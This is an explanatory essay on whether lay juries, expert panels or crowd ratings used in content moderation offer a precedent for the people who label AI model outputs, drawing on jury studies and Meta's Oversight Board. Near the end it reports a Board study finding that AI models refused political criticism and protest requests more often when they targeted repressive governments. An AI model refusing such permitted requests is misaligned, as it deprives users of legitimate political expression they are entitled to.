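# Lay juries in content moderation as a precedent for labeling AI model outputs

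## What a lay panel, a case and a label are

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break the law or an online platform's own rules and deciding what happens to them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) defines the term broadly to include both automated and human work, and to cover demoting a post, cutting off the income from it or suspending its author, as well as removing it. Employees, contractors and software do most of this work, but some platforms and research groups have also tried having lay people judge individual posts. Lay people are those without professional training in the matter they judge.

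To train a chatbot, AI developers similarly need people to judge which of its replies are good. Many of those replies touch on politics, religion, health or family quarrels, where it is not obvious whose opinion should count. The moderation experiments are a natural place to look for guidance, though how much they offer is disputed.

### How a platform decides on a reported post

Moderation starts with written rules. Staff at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, write its rules, which are called the Community Standards. Software applies them first. According to Meta's *Detecting violations*, that software removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it, though this share can only count the violations Meta knows about.

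Human reviewers handle posts that the software misses or is unsure about. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer gets a queue of posts and judges them individually. Some are quick to judge, such as a nude photograph the software missed. Others require context. Whether a comment is bullying often depends on how the two people know each other, and a word with a history as a racial slur can be an insult from one person and a form of self-empowerment from another. These posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them on to specialists.

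EU law also sets a procedure around the decision. Anyone may report a post as illegal by explaining why and giving its exact location. If the platform then restricts the post, it must give the author its reasons, including whether it used automated means to decide. Except on smaller platforms, the author and anyone whose report the platform rejected have at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of" qualified staff and may not leave them to software alone. Verfassungsblog (2024) points out that this wording seems to let staff supervise the process without examining every complaint. Someone who is still unhappy can go to an outside dispute body, which has 90 days to decide (180 in very complex disputes) and whose decision does not bind either side. To be certified, the body must show expertise in the relevant kind of illegal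 content or in platform rules, so the law leans towards experts at this last stage before the courts.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through the platforms' own complaint systems. A platform's first decision on a contested post therefore can't safely be assumed correct. The 30 percent figure is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good argument.

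People are doing a shrinking share of this work. Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, keeping people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, states that Meta has already moved roughly half of human review requests to large language models. The choice in moderation now includes AI systems as well as paid reviewers and lay people, and a lay panel would work alongside or above those systems.

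### How a judgment becomes a label

A label is a recorded human judgment on an item, which a developer uses to train or test a model. Moderation already produces many labels. The Decoder reports that the language models Meta uses for moderation learned from past decisions by human reviewers. A contractor's ruling on one comment can therefore affect what software does with a different comment years later.

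With chatbots the process is more deliberate. A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This training makes it fluent, but not necessarily honest, polite or safe. The developer therefore asks people to compare two model outputs (replies to the same prompt) and pick the better one, or sometimes to rate a single output on a scale. The developer collects many such choices and can use them in two ways.

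One way to use the labels is to train a separate scorer, called a reward model, to give the outputs people chose higher scores than the ones they rejected. If output A scores a and output B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is usually 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and scores of 2 and 1 mean about 73 percent. The chatbot then writes new outputs, the scorer rates them, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The people who supplied the labels never see most of these outputs.

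The alternative trains the chatbot directly, without a scorer, making the chosen output of each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Some developers also have another AI model do the comparing by following a list of written principles. People's judgment then enters mainly through the principles they write.

### Crowds, juries and forums

The simplest task to give lay people is a crowd rating, in which people judge the same item independently and a formula combines their scores. The formula may be a plain average or what researchers call bridging-based aggregation, under which an item scores well only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Suppose 60 people approve of a correction to a post and 40 do not. A majority count would accept the correction, but a bridging formula would reject it if all 60 came from one political camp and all 40 from the other.

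A lay jury is a small group of lay people who together give one verdict on one case. The members usually hold a structured discussion, called deliberation, before they vote or rate. The format is modeled on the courtroom. Hans, Diamond and colleagues (2024) report in *Judgment by Peers* that close to two-thirds of the world's countries still rely to some extent on lay people to decide criminal cases. They give two main reasons for the practice. A group from the community brings a wider range of experience to the facts than a single judge does, and its members can test one another's readings of the evidence. The public may also accept a verdict more readily when people like themselves had a part in it.

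Both reasons depend on who sits on the panel. Most jury systems draw names at random, but as Hans and colleagues describe, the lists often leave out people who have not registered to vote, and in the United States some lawyers still use their right to strike jurors to discriminate by race. England's lay magistrates, who volunteer, remain unrepresentative of the population despite several attempts to change that. An online panel of volunteers is more like the magistrates than a jury in this respect. Many countries have lay and professional judges decide together. Austria's labor court seats a law-trained judge beside one lay judge for employers and one for employees, an old arrangement that resembles bridging on a very small scale.

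A public forum gathers a larger group, often a sample of the population, to discuss a principle or a policy. The participants' votes or recommendations go to whoever makes the rules. The forum doesn't decide whether individual posts stay up.

### Cases and rules

The difference between deciding a case and deciding a rule comes up throughout this subject. Suppose someone writes "you greedy pig, I hope you choke on it" under a friend's birthday photograph, and a stranger reports the comment. Deciding whether to remove it is a case-level judgment. Deciding whether insults between friends should count as bullying when the target has not complained is a rule-level judgment, because the answer will govern many posts.

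A woman might ask a chatbot whether she may stop visiting her father, who has dementia and no longer recognizes her, and the chatbot might reply that she has no duty to keep visiting. A person who rates this reply below one that sets out considerations on both sides makes a case-level judgment. The rule-level question is whether chatbots should give personal moral advice at all.

Rules do not remove the need for case-level judgments. If a rule exempts friends, someone still has to decide whether two particular people are friends. A borderline case is one on which informed people disagree even though they apply the same rule, and the choice of judge matters most in such cases. A long enough run of case-level judgments amounts to a rule, whether or not anyone writes it down, and this is roughly what a reward model learns from labels.

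### Measuring agreement

Studies of lay judgment mostly report how closely one set of judgments matches another, and three measures come up again and again.

Correlation applies to ratings on a scale. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items that get above-average ratings from one group also get them from the other. Say a crowd rates the accuracy of three posts at 2, 4 and 6 out of 7, and experts rate the same posts 1, 5 and 6. The correlation is about 0.94. It would be the same if the crowd had rated every post one point higher, so a crowd can be systematically too generous and still correlate well with experts.

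The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well ratings sort items into two classes, such as false and true posts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false post gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose two false posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true posts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false post with a true one, and the false post scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A platform still has to choose the score at which it takes a post down, because the AUC does not set that threshold.

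Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two reviewers each remove 10 of the same 100 posts and have 5 removals in common, they agree on 90 posts (5 removed, 85 kept). Two people who each removed 10 posts at random would agree on 82 on average. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or about 0.44. If each reviewer had removed half the posts and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50 and kappa would be 0.8. Raw agreement percentages are therefore hard to compare across studies with different mixes of posts.

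### Accuracy against what?

These measures count as accuracy only when one of the two sets of judgments is a benchmark, meaning that researchers treat it as correct. For factual claims, the benchmark is usually the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, who research claims and rate their truth. For rule violations, it tends to be the judgments of a platform's senior staff.

A mistake is a departure from somebody's verdict, so the choice of whose verdict counts as correct can determine how accurate a moderation system appears. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta claims its new AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans, while staff who spoke to the Guardian describe systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement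 with AI* (2026), the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and the 13 percent figure presumably rests on a comparison of this kind. The critics may have different judges in mind, or may be thinking of hard cases, which an average error rate reflects poorly. The early results that Meta publishes concern login scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, where the right answer is fairly clear once one has the facts.

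Even on questions of fact, using fact-checkers as the benchmark is open to challenge. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) relays the argument that fact-checkers aim at an objective truth that evidence can establish, whereas X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, relies on consensus between people with different perspectives. On that view, scoring Community Notes against fact-checkers measures something the system was not built to produce.

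Questions of value are harder still, because there is no known correct answer to a case like that of the woman with the ailing father. A panel of ethicists could set the standard, but ethicists disagree with one another, and it is not clear why their majority view should decide. Researchers can instead check whether a second panel would reach the same verdict, or whether the verdict matches what the wider population thinks. Both checks are useful, but two panels can agree because they share a prejudice, and a representative panel will reproduce the population's mistakes.

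### Who should decide

There are five competing positions on who should decide contested moderation cases and whether the answer applies to AI models. Supporters of user juries want small groups of users, preferably drawn at random, to discuss contested cases and decide them, because users live under the rules and know the context. Supporters of expert panels, such as the Oversight Board that reviews some of Meta's decisions, think hard cases need trained people who can set their own opinions aside and give reasons. Supporters of cross-partisan aggregation think raters don't need to meet, because a verdict approved by raters who usually disagree counts for more than a majority vote or an expert's credentials. Supporters of public forums want lay people to settle the rules and leave the cases to staff and machines. Skeptics about the precedent argue that, whichever of these works best for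 posts, the results do not carry over to model outputs, because labels train a system and contested value questions often have no agreed answer.

The camps overlap more than this suggests. Supporters of juries, like supporters of aggregation, trust lay people to decide cases, but the two groups disagree about whether discussion improves a verdict or only lets confident members sway the rest. Jury supporters and forum supporters both believe in discussion but disagree about what people should discuss.

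If a question has a right answer that takes training to find, lay panels have to show that they can find it, and comparing them with professional fact-checkers is a fair test. Training may not help much when the question is what a community should tolerate. Panels also differ in perceived legitimacy, which is how far people think a decision-maker has the right to decide and should be obeyed. Jury supporters expect users to accept verdicts from their peers, but the respondents in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) strongly preferred an expert panel.

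Mohammadi and colleagues describe expert evaluation as often accurate but too expensive to apply at scale, and automated methods as prone to the biases of their training data. Any alternative has to reach enough posts, soon enough, to matter. Its coverage is the share of items needing a judgment that receive one. A panel that rules perfectly on 50 of 1,000 disputed posts has a coverage of only 5 percent. Coverage matters less to skeptics about the precedent, since a chatbot's developer needs only enough labels to train on, not a verdict on every output. They worry more about what happens when training applies a panel's verdict to prompts that no panel member saw.

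## The case for juries of users

Jenny Fan designed a jury for social media as her degree project at Harvard in 2019. In *Doing social media justice*, a profile by her master's program, Harvard MDE, she says that current moderation methods do little to build public trust. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, also argued for the idea in the Atlantic article *A Jury of Random People Can Do Wonders for Facebook* (2019). Fan and the computer scientist Amy Zhang then worked out the proposal in detail and first tested it in *Digital Juries* (2020).

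### Why users should judge users

The case for user juries starts with an objection to concentrated power. On most large platforms, one company writes the rules, enforces them and handles complaints about its decisions. Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, call this arrangement autocratic. They see the same problem in volunteer moderation. On Reddit, moderators make and enforce the rules of each community, or subreddit, and a senior moderator can ban members or dismiss other moderators without anyone else's agreement.

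Jury supporters then claim that people who live under rules should have a share in applying them. A critic can object that newspapers choose which letters to print without consulting their readers, and that users who dislike a platform can leave it or adjust their own feed. Supporters reply that leaving often means losing friends or customers. A working paper from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that giving individuals more control does not solve the problems that sensational and divisive posts cause for a whole community or country. But the paper proposes assemblies modeled on citizens' assemblies, so one can accept its reasoning and still not want juries to decide cases.

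Even if the claim is true, a jury gives a say to perhaps six people. Everyone else consents only in the sense that they could have been chosen. This is a weaker form of consent than voting, but courtroom juries rely on much the same kind.

Supporters also say that peers understand things that staff miss. Micek and Solovey cite a study by Haimson and colleagues (2021), which found that moderators removed posts in which Black and transgender users expressed their identities, treating them as racism or "adult" content even where they broke no rule. The study is good evidence that outsiders misread posts, but weaker evidence for juries, because most users of a very large platform are also outsiders to any given community. Jurors need to come from the right place to have local knowledge, and Micek and Solovey suggest separate pools for each region.

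The last argument for juries is that they could give users reasons for moderation decisions. *Effects of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization of Social Media Users* (Micek, 2022) cites an analysis in which 69 percent of removals on Reddit came with no feedback from a moderator, and a survey in which 37 percent of people whose posts Reddit moderators had removed did not understand why. Jurors who have to persuade one another will at least voice their reasons, but the author of the post benefits only if someone writes those reasons down, which courtroom juries in England and the United States usually do not do. A platform could also require its paid reviewers to explain their decisions, so this advantage is not unique to juries.

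Micek and Solovey hold that juries may be worth adopting for their democratic value if they produce outcomes similar to those of existing moderation. This is a fairly low standard. Someone who cares mainly about correct verdicts will want juries to do better than existing moderation, or at least evidence that they do no worse.

### One comment, five stages

Fan and Zhang divide the work of a digital jury into five stages: jury selection, onboarding, case trial, consensus formation and enforcement. The designer has choices to make at each stage of a case such as the "greedy pig" comment that a stranger reported under a friend's birthday photograph.

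The platform first has to decide who sits on the jury and how many jurors it needs. Suppose it draws six users at random from the country where the two friends live. Friends of the pair would know more about them but could hardly be impartial, and a call for volunteers might attract people with strong views about what others should be allowed to say.

Onboarding covers the jurors' incentives and preparation. The platform might pay them a few dollars and show them its bullying rule with two worked examples. If the rule doesn't mention jokes between friends, the six jurors will have to decide for themselves whether those jokes count as bullying, and another six might decide differently.

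The trial stage settles what evidence the jurors see and how they see it. The comment looks like abuse on its own, but it looks like a running joke if the jurors can also see that the friend replied with a laughing face and wrote the same words under the commenter's own photograph a year earlier. A jury is attractive because it can consider this context, but showing part of the friends' history to six strangers reduces their privacy, and neither friend asked for the case.

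Next the jurors have to reach a verdict. Suppose four of them think the comment is abuse and two recognize the joke. If they vote without talking, a majority rule removes the comment. If they talk first, one of the two might explain the joke and win over two others, and the comment stays up by four votes to two. A forceful juror could just as easily persuade everyone that the friend was hiding her distress. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested one part of this worry by changing jurors' pseudonyms so that they did not realize they had deliberated together before. Under a unanimity rule, a four-to-two vote either way produces a hung jury, and the platform needs a default for that case.

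At the enforcement stage, the platform acts on the verdict and decides what record to keep. It can treat the verdict as final or as advice, and apply it to the comment alone or also to the person who wrote it. If the platform publishes the verdict and expects reviewers to follow it in similar cases, the jury has in effect made a rule about insults between friends, although the platform asked it about only one comment.

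### What Fan and Zhang's jurors thought

Fan and Zhang recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and formed 15 juries of about six. Fan wrote three cases to be borderline, and every jury considered all three, one under each of three procedures, in random order.

In the procedure representing current practice, participants read the case and the platform's decision and rationale, but had no input. In blind voting, each juror separately scored the content's toxicity from 0 to 10 and chose penalties for the content and its author. Because these jurors never talked to each other, blind voting is closer to rating by a small crowd than to a courtroom jury. In the deliberation version, jurors cast the same votes after talking in a chatroom for at least four minutes. They could talk for as long as they liked and change their votes.

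Fan and Zhang report that participants, who rated each procedure after going through it, rated the jury procedures higher than current practice on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on efficacy. Deliberation scored higher than blind voting on care, meaning regard for people's own preferences. When asked to compare all three procedures, 55 percent of participants liked current practice least, and the other 45 percent liked one of the jury procedures least. Those who favored current practice mentioned its speed or trusted the expertise of paid moderators and algorithms.

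The design of the comparison favors juries. Participants had a vote in the two jury procedures and none in the third, and people may well think better of a process that gives them a say. The result shows how jurors feel about serving, which is useful if a platform has to recruit them. It is weak evidence of how the author of a removed post would feel, or the millions of users who will never be jurors. Surveys that asked people outside the jury include *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, in which experts rated highest, and *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025).

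Fan and Zhang's participants disagreed about whether a platform should have to enforce a jury's decision or could treat it as a recommendation. A platform that can overrule any verdict it dislikes keeps the power that supporters of juries object to, but if every verdict binds, a jury of six could force a company to keep up a post that the law requires it to remove. A platform could commit to enforcing every verdict unless the law forbids it, and publicly explain each exception. That would keep most of what supporters want, but the platform would also have to enforce some bad verdicts.

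### An experiment with real posts

Christopher Micek and Erin Solovey, of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, asked whether the choice of moderator makes people who read the posts more or less politically polarized. They recruited Reddit users who had commented in political communities. Of the 309 who expressed interest, 59 took part.

Some of them served as jurors. The researchers formed five liberal and five conservative juries of two to five members, without telling jurors that everyone on their jury had similar politics. The cases were real Reddit posts from late 2020 to August 2021, each with up to ten comments. Each side handled 105 posts that the researchers had rated as borderline. Each jury met online for an hour on each of two days, with six minutes per case to chat and vote. A jury could remove an item only if all members placed it in the same toxicity band and chose the same penalty.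 Otherwise the jury was hung and the item stayed up.

A separate group of 24 people then spent two weeks reading posts on a mock social network. Some saw a feed from which the juries had removed items, and others saw one that reflected the decisions Reddit's own moderators had made on the same posts. The readers did not know which feed they had. Before and after the two weeks, they answered questions about their political positions, their feelings toward each party and how much social distance they wanted from the other party's supporters.

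The moderation system had no significant effect on positions or feelings. For social distance, party and moderation system interacted significantly (p = 0.023). On average, readers of the jury feeds became slightly less polarized and readers of the other feeds slightly more. But the largest shift came from a group of three conservatives, and the difference between the two systems was not significant within either party. Micek and Solovey treat the overall result as null, which seems right.

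They also argue that juries would give users a say without making anyone's experience worse, but the data are too thin to support this. The four groups of readers had 10, 7, 4 and 3 members, so the study could easily have missed any harm or benefit that wasn't very large. The argument for juries needs evidence that the two systems affect readers about equally, and failing to find a difference among 24 people does not provide it.

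The juries removed far fewer posts than the moderators had. Liberal juries removed 6 posts and conservative juries 2, while Reddit's moderators had removed 76 and 72 from the same collections. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the posts. They included 100 in each collection because a moderator had intervened, then discarded anything they rated as clearly toxic. The jurors also worked from a general definition of harm, whereas the moderators enforced their own communities' rules. Hung juries left posts up as well, but this explains only a little of the gap, since jurors agreed that over 90 percent of items were fine.

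Some of the gap may still reflect a real difference in standards. Moderators may remove more than ordinary members would want, which would support the case for juries. Or jurors who see a thread for six minutes may have less reason to keep it civil than moderators who run the community every day. The results are consistent with either explanation.

As in Fan and Zhang's study, the jurors mostly thought the process fair and the verdicts satisfactory. Of the 30 who completed the final survey, eight wanted clearer rules and eight wanted more time. Two felt pressure from fellow jurors to change their votes, while others complained that some jurors refused to change theirs. Conservative jurors tended to see the system as a less legitimate use of a platform's power than liberals did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). These conservatives sat only with other conservatives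 and judged largely conservative content, so bias against their side is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Micek and Solovey think some of them opposed the regulation of online speech in principle, in which case a jury would not win their consent.

### Stakes, minorities and harm to jurors

The two studies involved 141 people, and no author lost a post or an account as a result. Fan's cases were invented, and Micek and Solovey's were months old when participants judged them. Supporters can point to user courts that have handled live cases, such as the volunteer committees that the Chinese platform Weibo ran between 2012 and 2014, which *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation* examines. It is hard to guess how real stakes would affect jurors, who might take more care over a verdict that counts, or less care once they had seen a few hundred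 cases.

A more basic objection is that most members of a user jury will usually come from the majority. If a minority makes up 10 percent of a platform's users, a random jury of six has a 53 percent chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of including none of them. A jury of twelve would cut the chance to 28 percent, but one or two minority jurors can still lose every vote.

When a hung jury leaves the post up, a unanimity rule lets one juror block a removal but not force one. This helps a minority author whose post annoys everyone else, but not the target of a slur that the other five jurors consider harmless. The juror who objects to the slur needs all five to agree before the post comes down.

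One reply is to choose the jury's makeup deliberately. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes jury learning, a system that lets moderators specify, say, more women on the jury for a comment that might be misogynistic. The software uses many annotators' past ratings to predict how each would respond to the new comment. It then draws 100 juries with the requested mix and shows the spread of their verdicts. This keeps a minority's view from being lost in an average. But it also gives up much of what supporters wanted from juries, because the annotators never see or discuss the comment, and the moderators who choose the mix strongly influence the result.

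Jury service may also distress the jurors. Paid reviewers encounter violence and abuse in their work, and a platform that gives their queue to users exposes those users to the same material. Micek and Solovey excluded nudity, graphic violence and the most toxic posts from their study, but five jurors still scored above the researchers' threshold for moderate secondary traumatic stress, which is distress from witnessing harm to others. The researchers sent them information about mental health support. Jurors answered the stress questions only at the end, so their scores may reflect how they felt before they began.

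Micek and Solovey propose letting software remove the easy cases, such as nudity and violence, and giving juries the rest. This suits juries, which supporters mainly want for borderline cases. The division works less well for hate speech, where a post can be borderline under the rules and still be painful to read. The jurors best able to recognize a coded slur are often the people it targets, so a platform that lets them decline such cases will lose the knowledge it wanted from them.

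## The case for expert panels: Meta's Oversight Board

Supporters of expert panels object mainly that juries need not write down their reasons. A reviewer who gets a similar post the next day learns nothing from a four-to-two vote. Trained panelists can tie a decision to a published rule and explain how they interpreted it. Once that explanation is public, others can apply it to new posts or dispute it.

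Supporters also want a standard that doesn't depend on the tastes of whoever is on the panel, and many look to human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, lets a state restrict expression only under a clear rule, for a recognized purpose such as protecting other people's rights, and no further than necessary. The treaty binds governments rather than companies, but its tests suit moderation well. A panel applying them would consider whether the author could have known that the rule covered the post, and whether a warning label would do instead of removal. Six jurors might consider the same things, but nobody requires them to.

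The last argument for expert panels is that they can resist pressure. An expert with a fixed term can protect a speaker whom most users dislike, and can also overrule the company if it can't dismiss her. Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and which the press often calls Facebook's supreme court, is the most developed attempt to build such a panel.

### Who sits on the Board and who pays for it

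The Oversight Board has 20 members, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes them as prominent figures from universities, the media and civil society. The Board's charter (2023) allows 11 to 40 members. It doesn't require a law degree, but members need experience deliberating in a group, skill at making and explaining decisions under a set of policies, and some familiarity with online speech. Their pay cannot depend on how they decide.

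Facebook (now Meta) chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other founding members. Members now largely choose their own successors. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members interviews candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the trustees of a separate trust appoint them. Meta and the public can suggest candidates. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

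Meta pays for the Board through the trust and can't take back money it has put in. The trust owns a company that employs the Board's staff and contracts with its members. Particle News' *Meta provides extra funding to Oversight Board to secure operations through 2028* reports that Meta committed more money on May 28, 2026, to keep the Board running through 2028. Neither side disclosed the amount, so the current cost of a decision is hard to estimate.

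### From a report to a ruling

Users can take a case to the Oversight Board when Meta removes their post or leaves up a post they reported, but only after appealing to Meta and losing. If the post is eligible, the user gets a reference number and has 15 days to submit the case. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult. Material the Board can't review includes private messages, anything on WhatsApp, copyright disputes and posts where a ruling to keep them up could expose Meta to criminal liability.

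A committee of members then has up to 90 days to choose which cases to hear, favoring those most likely to guide later decisions. The staff assign each chosen case to five members, at random as far as availability allows, with at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The panelists' names stay secret. They read a statement from the person who appealed, along with Meta's record of the case and its reasons for the decision, and can consult outside specialists such as linguists.

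Panel members deliberate in private, and none may abstain. They try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by majority, and the written decision includes any dissenting views. The other Board members see the draft before publication, and a majority of the full Board can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to decide standard cases within 90 days of announcing them. Someone who appeals to the Board may wait about 180 days, on top of the time Meta took over the earlier appeal.

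Urgent cases can get an expedited review, which Meta usually has to request and the co-chairs have to approve. The panel must then finish within 30 days, without a vote of the full Board. The Board can also issue a summary decision, a shorter form for cases in which Meta has already admitted its mistake.

Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are advisory, so Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days but can reject them.

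### A fake video of a Scottish councillor

In September 2026, the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-made video. TecnoAndroid's *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l’Oversight Board ribalta la scelta* reports that the video, from November 2025, showed a Labour councillor in Scotland seeming to accuse refugees of sexual violence, in words she had never spoken. It was in an album with photographs of named women at a protest against the far right.

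The councillor and another person reported the video as bullying. Meta's software did not send the reports to human review, and the video stayed up even after an appeal. The other person then went to the Board. Meta looked at the video again only then, and still found no violation. It argued that none of the outside organizations in its Trusted Partner program had flagged the video as misinformation, that the councillor was not a candidate in the coming election, and that the video might be satire and few people had engaged with it.

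A majority of the Board held that the video was hate speech. Meta had read the invented words as being about some refugees, whereas the majority read them as an accusation against refugees in general. A minority thought the target was the opinion attributed to the councillor, and that political speech should get more protection. On misinformation, most members wanted a prominent label marking the video as high-risk AI content. Some preferred a milder label, and others would have removed the video on this ground as well. They disagreed about how much restriction was necessary, a question that human rights law raises but often doesn't settle. On bullying, the Board agreed with Meta, because an elected official is a public figure and gets less protection than a private person.

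The majority's reading of the sentence about refugees does not seem to require special training, and six careful users could have reached it. The bullying question is a better argument for experts, since a jury might well have stretched the rule out of sympathy for the councillor, and the Board did not. The written decision also records a dissent that a later panel can take up, and it came with nine recommendations. The experts disagreed on two of the three questions, which suggests that the case was borderline in the sense used here, and their expertise did not make it less borderline. Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another.

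Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to take the video down. By then it was about ten months old.

### How one ruling can govern many posts

The usual objection to the Board is that it hears very few cases. If each of 20 members sat on ten standard five-member panels a year, the Board would decide 40 cases. Users challenge millions of moderation decisions under EU law, so the Board's coverage is close to zero by any measure.

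Supporters answer that coverage is the wrong measure, because one reasoned decision can settle thousands of similar cases. This is the best argument for the expert model, but it depends on the Board's reasoning reaching those other cases. The charter makes earlier decisions "highly persuasive" for later panels when the facts and policies are similar. Meta must also look for identical posts in a parallel context and treat them the same way, if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. Beyond that, Meta commits only to letting the decision inform its policy revisions. Unlike a lower court, which must follow a higher one, a Meta reviewer is not required to read the Board's reasoning.

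Precedent helps keep the Board's own decisions consistent. Suppose the Board's 20 members would split 11 to 9 on a post. A random panel of five would have a majority from the smaller side about 40 percent of the time (ignoring the regional seat and assuming that discussion changes no minds). With a 15 to 5 split, the figure falls to about 7 percent. So when the Board is closely divided, its verdict depends on the draw almost as much as a jury's does. The full Board can order a new panel, but it would be drawn from the same people. The main protection against this is members who feel bound by earlier decisions, a protection that a jury can't have if it sits once and leaves no reasons.

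Recommendations can reach further than rulings because they concern the rules for every user. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021, 74 percent of which Meta has implemented, is implementing or says it was already doing. Those in the last group may have changed nothing, so the share that made a difference may be lower. The recommendations led Meta to begin labeling content that people had made or altered with AI, although it never labeled the councillor's video.

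Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog summary of the Board's five-year report, reports that Instagram posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" (roughly, "down with Khamenei") rose by 29 percent after the Board ruled on Iranian protest content. If the ruling caused even part of that increase, one case affected many posts. But people may also have been using the slogan more for reasons unrelated to Meta.

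A precedent also can't correct a mistake that doesn't involve interpretation. In October 2026, just as nationwide protests were due, Meta took down accounts of the "No Kings" movement, which organizes protests against President Trump. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), Meta said that a spike in an account's "reading" behavior had mistakenly triggered its software. The Board replied that it had repeatedly warned of such failures around elections and that Meta should have had the accounts in cross-check, a program of extra safeguards for prominent users. A well-reasoned opinion on political speech would not have helped, because no one had judged the speech.

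The Board's reversals are weak evidence of how often Meta makes mistakes, because the committee looks for hard cases and every summary decision is one in which Meta has already changed its mind. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside dispute bodies that EU law provides for, is more informative because it takes ordinary disputes. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which more than half were eligible. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time when it could see the content. Like other reversal rates, this one covers only decisions that someone challenged. The Centre shows that outside review can handle far more cases than the Board does, though the Centre's decisions are not binding.

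### Dependence on Meta

Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* argued early on that the Board's credibility depends on its independence from the company, and therefore on the trust's independence. Meta funds the trust and appoints the trustees, who appoint the Board's members. Meta also decides on future funding after reading the trust's reports. It can refuse a panel's request for information that it thinks the panel does not reasonably need, and the Board can't change its procedure for reviewing cases without Meta's consent.

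The Board does have real protections. Meta cannot take back money once it is paid, and it cannot use its own part of the bylaws to remove an existing Board authority unless two-thirds of the members agree. The Board also criticizes Meta often and harshly. In its September 2026 rulings on AI videos, it found the company's safeguards fundamentally inadequate. So Meta does not seem to control what the Board says, but it can limit how much the Board's decisions affect it. Restoring or deleting one post takes little effort, and Meta may refuse advice that would require larger changes.

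This objection supports juries less than it might seem to, because a platform that ran user juries would also pay the jurors, choose the cases and write the instructions, and jurors who serve for an afternoon have no staff, budget or public voice to complain with.

### Twenty people for billions of users

The Board is an elite whose members help choose their successors. They must come from seven world regions, but the regions are very large. One covers both Japan and New Zealand, and the regional member in the councillor's case could have come from anywhere in Europe. A random jury of British users would probably have known more about the local dispute over housing for asylum seekers.

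Supporters reply that the Board can consult outsiders, since it invites public comments and its panels may request briefs from advocacy groups. Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* describes a pilot case on Meta's power to close accounts, which drew more than 750 comments. Many came from people who had lost an account with no explanation and no human to appeal to. The Board upheld the ban on an Instagram account with 70,000 followers that had threatened a journalist. But it also recommended that Meta let users explain themselves in writing when they appeal, and tell them when AI played a part in a penalty. Lay people supplied evidence about the rules, and experts decided the case. Whether that is enough depends on whether one thinks users are owed good decisions or a share in making them. Survey respondents who preferred expert panels to juries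 may care more about getting good decisions.

### AI models and Community Notes

In July 2026 the Board published its first evaluation of AI models. It asked ten of them for political criticism and protest material aimed at various governments. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the government was repressive. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that the questions were in English. It also reports that the Board could not determine the cause, but suggested bias in the training data or companies' caution about legal risk. The Board calls for independent experts to assess such models continuously in *An Export We Don’t Want*.

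The study is some evidence that an expert body can spot a pattern that no one would see in a single reply. It did not test experts as labelers, because the Board did not supply judgments on model outputs for a developer to train on. The Board also cannot order an AI company to do anything. Particle News notes that work beyond Meta would require changes to the Board's legal structure.

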